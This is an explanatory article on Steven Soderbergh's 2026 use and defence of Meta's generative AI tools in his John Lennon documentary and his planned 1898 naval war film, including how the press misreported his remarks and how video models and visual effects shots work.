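# Steven Soderbergh's defense of using AI in his films

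## What did Steven Soderbergh say about AI in April 2026?

In April 2026, the American film director Steven Soderbergh said that he had used generative AI in a documentary about the musician John Lennon and his wife, the artist Yoko Ono. He also said that he would use "a lot" of it in a film he hoped to make about the Spanish-American War of 1898. Commentators objected within days. Soderbergh replied that he was "not threatened" by the technology, and he was still defending his use of it when the documentary premiered at the Cannes Film Festival in May.

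Generative AI is software, trained on large collections of existing work, that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. A prompt is the instruction, usually written, for what the system should make. Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter after filming, using computer graphics, animation or compositing (layering separate images into one). Archival material is existing photographs, film, video and sound recordings that a documentary maker reuses, and it fills most of the Lennon film.

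Soderbergh, who was 63 in the spring of 2026, had long been winning prizes and trying out equipment. His first narrative feature, *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, won the Palme d'Or, the top prize at Cannes, in 1989. He was 26, and according to Vanity Fair no solo director had won it younger. Gore (2001) interviewed him in *Steven Soderbergh Unleashed* just after he won the Oscar for Best Director for *Traffic*. He shot *Unsane* (2018) and *High Flying Bird* (2019) on an iPhone, as Kotaku recalled when the argument about AI began. That spring he was also preparing to release a book on directing, built around the making of *Jaws*, as an app because he had decided the material did not work on paper.

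### The Filmmaker Magazine interview

Soderbergh made the remarks that started the argument in a long conversation with the critic Amy Taubin, Filmmaker Magazine's *Steven Soderbergh on Making The Christophers With Michaela Coel and Ian McKellen*. It was online by April 8, when Ruimy (2026) quoted it in *Steven Soderbergh to Direct Wagner Moura in Spanish-American War Movie* on the film blog World of Reel.

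Soderbergh was promoting *The Christophers*, in which Ian McKellen plays a once-famous painter who has made nothing of note in decades, and Michaela Coel plays a younger painter who forges art on the side. The older painter's children send her to work as his assistant and secretly finish a series of portraits he abandoned, which they plan to sell after his death. Most of the interview is about the film, including its acting, handheld camerawork and 18-day shoot. Soderbergh also praised new technology in general terms, for letting him work faster with fewer people and see something close to a finished scene while he could still change it. He thought his first three films would have been better if he had been able to work that way.

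AI came up when Taubin suggested that painting and cinema had both stalled around 1970 and that "facing down the horror of AI" was perhaps reviving them, then wondered whether the subject was too depressing to discuss. Soderbergh thought it was worth asking what the technology might be good at, and he gave the example of the Lennon documentary, which was almost finished. AI had helped him create "thematically surreal images that occupy a dream space rather than a literal space". He said the work had been fun because you needed a Ph.D. in literature to tell the software what to do. He added that it "desperately requires very close human supervision".

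The documentary is built on a radio interview that Lennon and Ono recorded on December 8, 1980, hours before Mark David Chapman shot Lennon dead. Soderbergh also told Taubin that archival stills made up 90 percent of the visuals, and that AI images filled 10 minutes of the 90-minute film, in "little pockets" where the couple talked philosophically and there was nothing literal to show.

Soderbergh said "a lot" in a later exchange. Taubin asked when the documentary would be finished. He said May, then listed other projects, ending with a Spanish-American War film he was trying to get made. "With ships and everything?" she asked, and began a sentence about what he would use for it. He finished it with, "A lot of AI." He did not explain what the AI would do, and moved on to casting and money. He had one actor, Wagner Moura, and two studios "circling", and everything depended on how cheaply he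 could make the film.

### How "a lot" reached the wrong film

Soderbergh made two statements, one about a nearly complete documentary and one about a war film that had no funding yet. Some coverage treated them as one statement, and two articles in the same publication show how easily that happened.

The earlier article, The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh teases "a lot of AI" in his upcoming movies*, was openly hostile and called generative AI "the plagiarism machine", but it had the facts right. The text gave the 10-minute figure for the documentary and applied "a lot" to the war film. Only the plural "movies" in the headline blurred the two. The following week, The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh offers a bunch of the usual justifications* opened by saying that he "plans to include 'a lot' of AI" in the documentary about Lennon and Ono. He had said that about the war film, which the article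 didn't mention. Kotaku made a milder version of the same mistake when it reported that audiences could expect "a lot of AI" in Soderbergh's upcoming projects and then named the Lennon film as one of them.

The distinction was easy to keep. Criterion's *Not I, AI* (2026), a weekly roundup of film writing, kept it in one sentence, with "just a smidgeon" of AI for the documentary and "a lot" for the war film.

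People were more alarmed by another misreading, that Soderbergh was using AI to resurrect Lennon. No Film School's *Did Steven Soderbergh Cross a Line Using AI* described headlines "all over" that balked at the idea. Resurrecting Lennon would have meant making a digital replica, a computer-made imitation of a real person's face, body or voice, and nothing in the Filmmaker Magazine interview suggests one. Soderbergh complained about the rumor a few weeks later in an interview with the trade publication Deadline, quoted in Simpson's *I asked Sean and he said, ‘Oh, he would’ve wanted to engage’*. He said people had "jumped to the absolute worst conclusion" and asked whether he looked like somebody who would do that. After the film had screened, Associated Press' *Steven Soderbergh used AI in a documentary about John Lennon* (2026) confirmed that it contains no deepfakes of Lennon, which are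 digital replicas made to pass as real.

Ten minutes of AI in a 90-minute documentary is about 11 percent, so "heavy use" is a poor description by running time. Screen Daily's *Uneven Cannes Special Screening* (2026) lists the finished film at 97 minutes, which brings the share closer to the 10 percent Soderbergh has since cited. But if nine-tenths of the visuals already existed as archival material, AI probably supplied most of the images invented for the film. A viewer who cares about who does the inventing could reasonably find the 10 percent figure misleadingly small.

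"Heavy use" fairly describes what Soderbergh intended for the war film, since he said "a lot" himself, but in April it was still only a plan. In *They Killed His 'Star Wars' Film*, a mid-April interview in The Daily Beast, he said that he did not have the money yet and that it "remains to be seen" whether AI could produce the sea battles he had in mind to a standard that satisfied him.

### "Where's the smoke here?"

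Variety ran its own interview with Soderbergh over the weekend of April 11, just after *The Christophers* opened in limited release. *Steven Soderbergh Doubles Down on AI Use in Next Movie* (Ruimy, 2026) reported on it that Saturday. Emanuel Levy's *Christophers, The* (2026) reproduces most of the interview, and Bang Premier's *'I'm just not threatened by it'* quotes his answer about AI slightly more fully.

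"This is mystifying to me," Soderbergh said of the reaction. He said he had learned of it from people who looked at him as if they had seen his chest X-ray. When they read his words back to him, he wondered, "Where's the smoke here?" His remark about AI, "I'm just not threatened by it," made the headlines. He said he was scared only of things he did not understand, so he had "felt obligated to engage with it". For the documentary, he had used the tool to make surreal images that he could not have shot, and that ten years earlier he would have had to buy from a visual effects house at "an unbelievable cost".

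Soderbergh was less optimistic about the future than the headlines made him sound. He thought AI was neither the solution to everything nor the death of everything, and he could imagine people looking back on it in five years as "a fun phase". He said that some people he loved and respected refused to use it, which was their privilege, but that he was not built that way.

Levy and Bang Premier present all of these remarks as being about the Lennon film, which may partly explain Soderbergh's bafflement. If he was thinking of ten minutes of dream imagery, he might sincerely have seen no cause for alarm, while readers who had just learned that a war epic would contain "a lot of AI" would see plenty. His answer to Variety doesn't defend that larger plan.

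Soderbergh had also said before the controversy that he did not feel threatened by AI. The Playlist's *Steven Soderbergh Doesn’t Think A.I. Is A Writing Threat Yet* cited a Variety interview from June 2023, during the Hollywood writers' strike, in which he said he was not afraid of AI as a writer. He allowed that he might be "the Neville Chamberlain of this subject", after the British prime minister who misjudged Hitler. In January 2025, The Daily Beast's *Steven Soderbergh Defends AI in Film* quoted him in words closer to those he used in 2026. He said of AI that "it can't finish anything. So I'm not threatened by it", and immediately added, "Writers should be threatened by it."

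The April 2026 answer has nothing like that second sentence. In 2025 he was clearly talking about his own position as a director, and he named another group whose position was worse. Without that qualification, readers could easily take "not threatened" as a claim about everyone's job.

### Promoting a film about forgery

In April 2026, the Daily Beast asked Soderbergh, with the forger in *The Christophers* in mind, whether he had ever thought of making a film in someone else's style. He said he did it constantly. *The Christophers* was his attempt at a John Schlesinger film, and he had rewatched Schlesinger's *Sunday Bloody Sunday* to guide his decisions. He drew the comparison with AI himself, saying this was what people were "railing against with AI, basically, right?" He called himself "a synthesist, as opposed to an originator".

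Other writers were less kind when they linked the film to his comments on AI. Salon (2026) wrote on April 17, the day of the film's wider release, that the comments had "frustratingly soured" it, and found his portrait of an artist losing his touch "disappointingly apt". ArtReview introduced an interview about originality and ethics by pairing the AI controversy with the film's plot.

Soderbergh had already said in the January 2025 interview, while promoting the ghost story *Presence*, that what an AI system does to generate a version of something "is what I do", so these ideas did not come from the forgery film. They reached a different audience in April 2026, when he was promoting a film about who may finish another artist's work and had just disclosed that software had helped to finish one of his own.

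### From Deadline to Cannes

Soderbergh discussed the part that Meta, Facebook's owner, played in the documentary in the Deadline interview, which The Independent's *John Lennon documentary director Steven Soderbergh defends using AI-generated scenes in film* (2026) quoted at length on May 5. The April interviews with Filmmaker Magazine and The Daily Beast contain no mention of the company. He told Deadline that he had been running out of money, and that Meta had offered to provide the technology and finish the film if he would test its tools. He put the AI share at 10 percent and called AI a "very emotional subject". He also distinguished images meant to fool a viewer from obviously artificial ones like his own.

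In the same interview, he distinguished the war film from the documentary more carefully than he had in April. GMX's *Steven Soderbergh believes AI will make his war film 'better'* reports that he listed conventional VFX, miniatures, and AI as ways to stage a naval battle with scores of warships from 1898. He said he couldn't see how AI would be better for scenes that depend on performance.

The documentary, now titled *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, went to Cannes as a Special Screening, outside the main competition. It premiered on Saturday, May 16, according to the Associated Press, which interviewed Soderbergh there the same day. He said he had expected the strong response: "I knew what was coming." Nobody accepts an offer like Meta's, he explained, without knowing that it will draw some criticism.

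This is hard to reconcile with the word "mystifying", which he used five weeks earlier. Both statements could be true if he had expected anger about Meta and was then surprised that it came sooner, over a few sentences in a film magazine that did not mention the company. But the documentary was almost finished when he spoke to Taubin, and Meta's offer allowed him to finish it, so he had presumably accepted the deal by then. The May account is more believable.

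## How was AI used in the John Lennon documentary?

Soderbergh's documentary was complete except for about a tenth of its visuals when he accepted Meta's offer. Meta's software filled the gap with short surreal sequences, including crying babies in 1960s clothes and a caveman winking by a fire. These visuals were missing because the film's main source is a sound recording, parts of which are about ideas that nobody could have photographed.

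### A recording with no pictures

Lennon and Ono gave the interview at home in the Dakota, an apartment building in New York, to a crew from KFRC in San Francisco. KFRC was an RKO station, so some articles call this the KFRC interview and others the RKO interview. Screen Daily names four visitors, Laurie Kaye, Dave Sholin, Ron Hummel and Bert Keane. According to NME's *Steven Soderbergh wants to give you one last moment with John Lennon*, Kaye was the host, Sholin was the station's music director, and Hummel was the engineer and producer. The couple were promoting their new album, *Double Fantasy*, after Lennon's five years out of the spotlight.

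The crew had instructions to ask about the album and not the Beatles, but Lennon brought up the Beatles himself. He also described a typical day, which began with coffee at 6 a.m. and included making breakfast for his young son Sean and refusing him sugary cereals. Ono said that the sexual revolution of the 1960s had really been for men only. A documentary maker with access to the family's photographs can show them while Lennon talks about Sean, but Ono's remark is much harder to illustrate.

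TheWrap's *John Lennon* (2026) notes that the couple also gave long interviews to magazines that autumn, but this one was meant for radio, so the audio quality was high. The critic Ben Kenigsberg writes in *John Lennon* (2026) that, according to the film, the crew used a special set-up with chromium dioxide tape to disturb the couple as little as possible.

The recording is probably about two hours and 45 minutes long. TheWrap gave that figure, and NME gave a similar one of around two hours and 40 minutes. Associated Press called it a two-hour conversation and The A.V. Club called it a three-hour one, but both figures look rounded.

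Accounts also differ on how much of the interview the public had already heard. The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta’s AI in his Lennon documentary. Critics hated it* calls it "never-before-released", which is wrong. NME and Rolling Stone UK (2026) both report that an edited version aired at the time as a memorial special. NME more carefully says that most of the material had never been heard.

The film doesn't contain the whole conversation either, although the Cannes Film Festival promises "the complete interview for the first time" in its *John Lennon* (2026) synopsis. The festival lists the film at 100 minutes and the reviews list it at 97, but the recording is 165 minutes long. Kenigsberg reports that Soderbergh told Deadline he had shortened the interview but kept its order and flow. Even if Lennon and Ono talked for all 97 minutes, the film would include only 59 percent of the recording.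 The real share is lower because the film also has songs and new interviews with three of the radio crew.

### Covering the sound

The producer Nancy Saslow persuaded Kaye and her colleagues to license the recording, which they had held for more than four decades, and brought Soderbergh in to direct. Deadline's *Steven Soderbergh Shopping Documentary On Final Interview Of John Lennon* (2025) reported in April that he was already in production, was looking for a distributor, and would finish by the end of 2025. He was still finishing the film in April 2026.

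In his later interview with Deadline, which The Independent quoted, Soderbergh said he and his team first organized the conversation into chapters. They then looked for passages about a specific experience, song or person, and covered those with archival material. That left gaps only in the abstract passages.

For the archival part, Soderbergh and his editor, Nancy Main, used more than 1,000 photographs and clips, along with 64 excerpts of music. If 1,000 items filled the roughly 87 minutes without AI images, each would be on screen for about five seconds, and for less once the new interviews are counted. TheWrap's critic described a similarly fast pace, with the camera moving to a different photograph with every line, sometimes with every phrase, and compared parts of the film to a "hyperkinetic photo album".

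Soderbergh told Filmmaker Magazine that 90 percent of the visuals were "archival stills", but PetaPixel's *Steven Soderbergh Confirms Use of AI Images* (2026) and the reviews describe a mixture of stills and footage. He also altered some of the photographs, and Screen Daily's critic complained of the digital watercolor effects, flashes of light and other treatments laid over them. The review discusses these effects separately from the AI sequences, and it is unclear what software produced them. The 10 percent figure therefore seems to count only the sequences that AI generated outright, not the photographs Soderbergh altered in other ways.

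Soderbergh told Associated Press that he worked on everything else for as long as he could before deciding what to do about the holes in the film. He wanted images that would work as metaphors for what Lennon and Ono were saying. In ArtReview's *The Interview*, he said the other choice was to find a way to use archival material for these passages as well, which seemed to him "really suboptimal". He therefore had another way to finish the film, though he disliked it.

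### Meta's offer

Soderbergh told Deadline that he and his team were already experimenting with AI before he made a deal with Meta. He was struggling to put his ideas into words, and the money was beginning to run out. He said Meta told him the timing was good because it needed a filmmaker to "stress test" some tools it was developing, and in return it would "finish the movie".

Soderbergh doesn't say in his account who approached whom, or which AI tools he had been using until then. But if he has the order of events right, Meta didn't give him the idea of using AI. Its offer may still explain why AI filled the whole gap, since he was short of money and had found only one company willing to complete those scenes.

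Stress testing software means pushing it hard under real working conditions to see where it fails. NME reports that Meta had not yet released the tools, so Soderbergh got to use software he couldn't have bought, and Meta got an Oscar-winning director's reactions before launch. The company had made a similar arrangement before. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* reports that Meta worked with Blumhouse, the production company behind *Get Out*, while developing its Movie Gen video tools. The same article describes Runway, a maker of AI video software, building a custom model for the studio Lionsgate from the studio's film archive.

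Meta's role became public in early May 2026 with the Deadline interview, and Meta made its own announcement on May 11, five days before the premiere. Articles written after the premiere are unclear about this timing. The Associated Press described Soderbergh accepting Meta's tools and then wrote that there was an uproar when he "let the news out earlier this year", but the uproar in April was only about the use of AI, before Meta's role was public.

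It is less clear what Meta paid for. Creative Bloq's *New John Lennon documentary will be a controversial test for AI video* (2026) says that the company provided the technology for free, which fairly paraphrases what Soderbergh told Deadline. The Next Web goes further and says that Meta partly financed the film and provided "funding to complete the project", but it gives no source. In its announcement, Meta (2026) calls itself the film's "technology partner" and doesn't mention money. Kenigsberg also lists the company as the film's presenter.

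Soderbergh's phrase "finish the movie" could mean that Meta gave him cash, or that Meta's staff and computers did the remaining work, which would have saved him money. Meta supplied the tools and evidently covered at least some of the cost of completing the AI sequences. Neither side has published a budget or a sum.

Meta also used the film in its own publicity. Its May 11 announcement was mainly about a new multi-year sponsorship of the Cannes festival, in which it replaced TikTok, according to AFP's *Cannes Festival signs up Meta as sponsor amid AI fears* (2026). Most of the text promotes camera glasses, translation and social media. The Lennon documentary is the only film it discusses, as "a practical example of how AI can support a director's creative process". No public evidence connects the sponsorship to the festival's decision to show the film. But Meta could point to a Soderbergh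 premiere in its first year as sponsor, which was probably worth more to it than the ten minutes of video cost.

### What the AI images show

When the Associated Press asked about his prompts, Soderbergh described circles of light that come out of nowhere and a black rose that turns into "a Busby Berkeley thing" and then into a red rose. Berkeley choreographed 1930s Hollywood musicals and filmed dancers from overhead so that they formed patterns that opened and closed, rather like petals.

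Critics describe more than lights and flowers in the film. TheWrap mentions a split screen with lovers caressing on one side and paint colors mixing on the other. Kenigsberg saw a baby walking through a misty hallway, and the winking caveman. According to Screen Daily, the caveman sequence illustrates traditional ideas of maleness, and a mention of Napoleon is accompanied by imaginary footage of him. Its critic found some images abstract but most figurative, meaning they show recognizable people and things.

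Soderbergh has explained the sequence with the crying babies more fully than any other. The babies are about a year old and wear tie-dye, and he told Deadline, in remarks that Simpson quoted, that they comically illustrate something Lennon is talking about. He said you couldn't shoot such a scene, and that if you somehow did, it would stop being funny once people knew the babies were real. This is his best example, because viewers can laugh when they know that no child was upset.

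The AI image of Napoleon is a much worse fit for the "dream space" that Soderbergh described to Filmmaker Magazine. Illustrating the word "Napoleon" with a picture of him is very literal, and many painted portraits of him already exist. Existing pictures could therefore have covered this passage, although the AI image may belong to a longer sequence in which a portrait would have looked out of place.

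Soderbergh seems to have worked on these images largely through other people. "I wasn't very articulate to the people I was working with," he told the Associated Press, because what he wanted to see was hard to describe. He did not say whether these people worked for Meta or for him. They presumably turned his descriptions into prompts, at least some of the time, and showed him the results. He valued quickly having something in front of him to respond to. TheWrap likewise reports that the images were adjusted to his specifications after the software produced a first version.

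He had described the same routine to The Daily Beast in April, borrowing a motto from Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull, "Be wrong as fast as you can." He used the early versions to find out what he didn't want. He told ArtReview that nobody just puts a coin in and gets the right picture out. This is close to how a director comments on a visual effects artist's rough versions, and the main difference is how long the director waits for the next one.

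### How a text-to-video model makes a clip

A text-to-video model is an AI system that generates a short video clip from a written description, sometimes with a reference image. Neither Soderbergh nor Meta has named the model used for the Lennon sequences. In its announcement, Meta names Muse Spark as the model that powers its chat assistant but doesn't connect it with the film.

However, many text-to-video models work in broadly the same way, and *Movie Gen*, a paper Meta published in October 2024, describes one of the company's own models in detail. That model was old by the time Soderbergh finished his film, and there is no evidence that he used it, but it serves as an example of the method.

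To train a video model, engineers start by collecting many clips and pairing each with a written caption. For Movie Gen, Meta used about 100 million videos and a billion still images, and had another AI model write detailed captions for the videos. Training on these pairs adjusts the model until it can relate words such as "rose" or "slowly opens" to particular shapes and movements.

The model works only on a compressed version of the video, because raw video contains too much data for it to handle directly. A 16-second Movie Gen clip has 256 frames. If each frame measures 768 by 768 pixels, with three color values per pixel, the clip comes to about 453 million numbers. A separate network called an autoencoder shrinks the clip by a factor of eight in height, width and time, and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining point. That leaves about 4.7 million numbers, one ninety-sixth of the original.

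**Learning to remove noise.** During training, the engineers mix each compressed clip with random noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television. If *x* is the clip and *n* is the noise, the mixture is roughly

*t* · *x* + (1 − *t*) · *n*

where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the clean clip. The model receives the mixture, the caption and the value of *t*, and it has to predict *x* − *n*, which is the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. The engineers compare the prediction with the right answer and adjust the model to reduce the error, and they repeat this an enormous number of times. The technique is called flow matching, and it is a close relative of the "diffusion" method that many other image and video generators use.

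When somebody types a prompt, the software generates random noise. The model predicts which direction leads toward a clip that fits the prompt, and the software moves a small step that way. This repeats for a few dozen steps, with a new prediction each time. Large shapes tend to settle before fine detail. The model processes all the frames together, which helps a rose stay the same rose from one moment to the next.

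**Guidance from the prompt.** Left to itself, the model may follow the prompt only loosely. A common remedy is to make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

guided direction = *without* + *w* · (*with* − *without*)

If *w* is 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A larger *w* makes the clip follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety, and if *w* is too large, the picture starts to look garish or distorted.

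**Decoding.** The second half of the autoencoder expands the finished result into ordinary frames. In Movie Gen, another model then raises the frames to high definition.

This process explains much of what Soderbergh said about the work. The same prompt gives a different clip each time the software starts from different noise, so a director can have ten versions of a rose almost as easily as one. But nobody can tell from the prompt exactly what each version will look like, so someone has to watch them all and choose. The prompt also has to describe the whole idea, which is hard when the director wants a picture of a philosophical remark. Soderbergh was referring to this difficulty when he joked that you need a Ph.D. in literature.

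Newer systems rely less on words. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. It accepts images, video clips and audio as references alongside the prompt, so a director who can't describe a movement can supply an example of it. Soderbergh hasn't said whether Meta's unreleased tools let him do the same.

He also hasn't said how many clips he generated, but a rough calculation gives a sense of the scale, using a clip length and attempt counts assumed only for illustration. Ten percent of the 97-minute film is 582 seconds, which would take 117 clips if each stayed on screen for five seconds. At ten attempts per clip, the software would generate 1,170 clips, which together run about as long as the film. At thirty attempts per clip, it would generate 3,510 clips, or nearly five hours of footage.

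A director could watch even the larger amount in a day. Describing 117 shots and working out what was wrong with each failed attempt would take far longer, and this work is presumably what Soderbergh meant by "very close human supervision."

### No artificial Lennon

The film did not use AI to create a digital replica of Lennon, as the Associated Press confirmed after the screening. The reviews describe AI images of babies, cavemen, flowers and Napoleon, and none mentions an artificial Lennon or Ono. Lennon's words come from the 1980 tape.

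The news agency AFP reported otherwise, writing on May 11 that the film "features AI-generated footage of Lennon and his wife Yoko Ono". The article appeared five days before the premiere and gives no source for the claim. The writer probably shortened "AI-generated footage in a film about Lennon and Ono" and changed its meaning. The accounts from people who had seen the film are better evidence.

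Soderbergh chose not to create an AI replica of Lennon, although the technology would have allowed it. In 2024, Movie Gen could already generate video of a particular person from a photograph, and Soderbergh had hundreds of photographs of Lennon. Amateurs had made replicas with cruder tools. Creative Bloq describes an AI enthusiast's mock advertisement from 2023, harshly criticized at the time, in which Lennon's likeness said "give prompt a chance". Soderbergh's choice was important because people were quick to assume in April that the film had a replica.

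### What the Lennon family supplied and approved

Ono and Sean Ono Lennon gave Soderbergh access to their archive. According to Vanity Fair, Sean and the Lennon estate gave him access to the more than 1,000 archival images in the film. Soderbergh told NME that Ono and Sean knew about the recording but didn't ask for any creative input.

Sean was five when his father died, and Soderbergh doubted that he had ever heard the tape. The two men watched the film together in New York, and Soderbergh said Sean "seemed very pleased" and felt it represented his parents and their relationship accurately, which Soderbergh thought was all Sean cared about. Sean also seems to have supported the film at its premiere. The People's Movies' *John Lennon* (2026) reports that Soderbergh was too shy to address the audience, so Thierry Frémaux, the festival's delegate, read a speech Sean had written.

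Sean Lennon's best-known contribution is his answer when Soderbergh asked what John Lennon would have made of AI. Sean said his father "would've wanted to engage", because he loved all new technology, as the other Beatles did, and would have wanted to play with it to see what it could do. But according to Soderbergh, Sean also said they would never know how his father would have felt about it in the end.

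Coverage tended to omit that last part. The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh thinks John Lennon would have liked AI* wrote that Soderbergh had given assurances that Sean "signed off on the decision", and offered the remark as the evidence. The remark doesn't show that he did. Sean was guessing about his father's curiosity, and he neither approved particular images nor claimed that Lennon would have wanted them in a film about himself. The article also objects, fairly, that a man who lost his father at five can't have discussed emerging technology with him in any depth.

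Soderbergh has made the same argument himself. He told NME that Lennon's home studio was full of up-to-date equipment and that Lennon "was into that stuff". This is good evidence that Lennon would have tried the software, but little evidence about whether he would have liked a caveman shown over his and Ono's conversation, since a musician who enjoys new equipment can still be very particular about what ends up on the record.

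The family cooperated, and Sean apparently liked the finished film. Both points count in Soderbergh's favor, since he told Deadline that he had felt a "moral obligation" to Ono and Sean, among others, to make the best version he could, according to Eagle San Antonio's *Director Steven Soderbergh talks using AI in new John Lennon documentary*. But nearly everything known about Sean's opinion comes from Soderbergh, who has an interest in reporting it favorably, and he has not said what Ono thinks of the AI images.

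### Sales and release

The film premiered at Cannes without a distributor, more than a year after Deadline reported that Soderbergh was looking for one. Simpson wrote shortly before the festival that the film had no release date for that reason, and The Next Web confirmed after the premiere that nobody had bought it.

Screen Daily lists the agency CAA for American sales of the film and 193 for the rest of the world. 193 belongs to the producer Patrick Wachsberger and is backed by the studio Legendary. Yahoo's *Steven Soderbergh's John Lennon Movie Gets Major Update After Title Reveal* (2026) reports that 193 launched sales around the time of the festival and that the film was its first high-end documentary.

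These reports all date from May 2026. It is not clear whether a distributor has bought the film since then, or whether it had a release date by December. Most of the public argument about its AI images has therefore been among people who had not seen them.

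## What could AI do in the Spanish-American War film?

Soderbergh has described only one use of AI for the war film, which is in its sea battles. He told Deadline, in remarks that GMX reproduced, that he could build the deck of a warship but could not afford "scores of warships from 1898". AI could plausibly supply the background ships, provided that artists control where each one sits and check how it looks. That is harder than making images for the Lennon documentary, where a black rose opening did not have to look accurate.

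Soderbergh said he was "at a loss" to know how AI would be better in almost all situations that involve performance, though he treated face replacement as a separate matter. GMX overstated this when it summarized him as believing that AI can never replace real performances. For most locations, he would rather go to the real place and finish the scene in four hours. The plan, then, is to film actors on a physical deck and use AI for what lies beyond the rail.

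### A plan without a start date

In April 2026 Soderbergh had one actor for the film, Wagner Moura, the Brazilian star of *The Secret Agent*, and interest from two studios he did not name. He told Filmmaker Magazine that he needed "a few more people." He hoped the right cast would "eventize" the film, so that people would see it in a theater instead of waiting two months to stream it.

Soderbergh told ArtReview that spring that he was trying to set up a mid-range film for grown-ups and that it was "really grim". He did not name the film, but it was most likely the war film. If so, "mid-range" is his best public hint about its budget, and it would explain why he can't pay a visual effects house to create a fleet.

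Even the film's title is uncertain, and Soderbergh didn't give one in the interview. Ruimy suggested *Ascenso*, because Soderbergh's published log for 2025 lists work on two screenplays, *Ascenso* and *Bloodworth Manor*. The guess is reasonable, since *Ascenso* is a Spanish word.

By early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the film had funding, a full cast or a start date, or that Soderbergh had shot any of it. Meanwhile, Matt Reeves had stepped away from directing *The Batman: Part II* in October because of a family matter, and Taylor (2026), in *Steven Soderbergh to Complete Work on Matt Reeves’ ‘The Batman*, reported that Soderbergh would take over for the last weeks of filming. The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh to pitch in and help finish The Batman* quoted him as wanting to "generate footage that will integrate seamlessly with what's already been shot". He was talking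 about working with Reeves and his team, and neither his statement nor the studio's mentions AI, though the word "generate" might suggest it after the argument that spring.

Those last weeks of filming have run long. In mid-November, Franklin (2026) reported in *The Batman* that Andy Serkis had not yet filmed anything as Batman's butler, Alfred, and that the shoot would run into 2027. On December 1, COMICSBLOG.fr's *The Batman : Part II* reported that Soderbergh was still filming in the streets of London.

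This probably delays the war film a little, but it doesn't explain why the film hasn't started. Ruimy had already written in April that Soderbergh was not set to shoot anything in 2026. According to the studio, Soderbergh approached Reeves, and he probably wouldn't have offered to work on someone else's film if he were about to begin a naval epic. Soderbergh's commitment should end with the shoot, because Reeves plans to return for post-production.

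Moura also has a competing job in the *Ocean's Eleven* prequel. *Wagner Moura In Talks to Join ‘Ocean’s Eleven’ Prequel* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported the negotiations in June, and by the end of July Moura had confirmed to GQ that he would be in the film, according to Gazeta Digital's *Wagner Moura diz estar animado com novo filme*. Neither article suggests that he has left Soderbergh's project, but any start date now has to suit an actor who is more in demand than when Soderbergh first named him.

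### The fleets of 1898

The United States fought Spain from April to August 1898, during Cuba's war for independence from Spain. On May 1, Commodore George Dewey led six American warships into Manila Bay, in the Spanish-ruled Philippines, and destroyed a Spanish squadron, seven of whose ships fought in the battle. On July 3, four Spanish armored cruisers and two destroyers tried to escape the harbor of Santiago de Cuba. Four American battleships, two armored cruisers and two armed yachts took part in the blockade or the chase, and Spain lost all six ships.

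That makes 13 fighting ships in the first battle and 14 in the second. "Scores" would mean at least 40, so Soderbergh was either speaking loosely or counting other vessels. His script might include, for example, the convoy of about thirty transports that took the American army to Cuba.

The smaller number matters for his claim that he can't afford the battles. Effects artists would need at most 27 detailed warship models for Manila Bay and Santiago, and could build fewer because several ships were nearly identical. Three of the four Spanish cruisers at Santiago, for example, belonged to one class. Artists could also measure and photograph Dewey's flagship, the *Olympia*, which survives as a museum ship in Philadelphia. The cost would depend less on the number of ships than on how many shots show them, how closely, and how much water and smoke surrounds them.

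### One shot with conventional effects

Suppose the film has a five-second shot at Manila Bay. An officer stands near the stern of the *Olympia*. The *Baltimore*, *Raleigh*, *Petrel*, *Concord* and *Boston* follow in line behind him, in the order they kept during the battle. The crew films the actor on a built section of deck in front of a green screen. At 24 frames a second, the shot has 120 frames, and the same five ships have to appear correctly in all of them.

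Software first tracks fixed points on the deck from frame to frame to calculate how the real camera moved. Effects artists then give a virtual camera the same path in a 3D scene. Modelers build the ships from plans and photographs, with guns that turn and flags that move, and animators set the ships' course, speed and spacing.

Next comes the water. A common method builds the open sea from many overlapping waves of different lengths, each moving at the speed that physics requires. In deep water that speed is

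*c* = √(*gλ* / 2π)

where *c* is the wave's speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *λ* is the distance between crests. A 4-meter wave travels at about 2.5 meters per second and a 16-meter wave at about 5. Viewers don't know the formula, but they have seen enough water to notice when large waves move like small ones. Around each hull the artists add a more detailed simulation for the bow wave, wake and spray, and they simulate the gun smoke separately as a moving gas.

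Lighting artists place a virtual sun to match the light on the actor. A program called a renderer then calculates how light bounces off the steel, water and smoke, and turns the 3D scene into pictures. A complicated frame can take hours to render.

Finally, a compositor layers the pictures with the footage of the actor. For each pixel, the basic calculation is

result = *α* · *F* + (1 − *α*) · *B*

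where *F* is the color of the front layer, *B* is the color behind it and *α* is how much the front layer covers. The officer's coat has an *α* of 1 and hides the ships completely. Thin smoke might have an *α* of 0.3, so that 70 percent of the ship behind it shows through. The compositor also adds haze, blur and film grain so that the layers look as if one camera recorded them together.

The wave formula also explains Soderbergh's remark that miniatures in water are "usually not so great". On a 1:16 model, waves are one-sixteenth as long and so take a quarter of the time to pass. A crew can correct this by filming at 96 frames a second and playing the footage back at 24. But drops of water don't shrink with the model. A drop 4 millimeters wide looks the size of a tennis ball on screen, so the audience can tell that the scene is a miniature.

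Conventional effects are expensive at the start and then get cheaper. Artists have to finish a digital model of the *Baltimore* before the first shot of it, but they can still use that model for the fiftieth, with the same guns in the same places. If the director wants the *Petrel* farther left, an animator moves it and the computer renders the shot again.

### The same shot with generative tools

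The crew still builds the deck and films the actor. An artist then collects photographs of each ship and uses painting, AI generation or both to make a still image of it at the right angle and in the right light. This is a good stage for a naval historian to check the image, because a still is much easier to correct than a moving clip. The artist gives the approved image to a video model as a reference, along with a prompt describing the ship's movement, and the model generates a clip.

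The artist could ask for all five ships together or for one at a time. If, for example, each ship had a 50 percent chance of coming out right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right in the same clip would be 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, so the artist would need 32 attempts on average. Generating the ships separately would take an average of two attempts each, or ten in total. But somebody would then have to combine five clips whose light, haze and perspective may not match, so much of the compositing work would remain.

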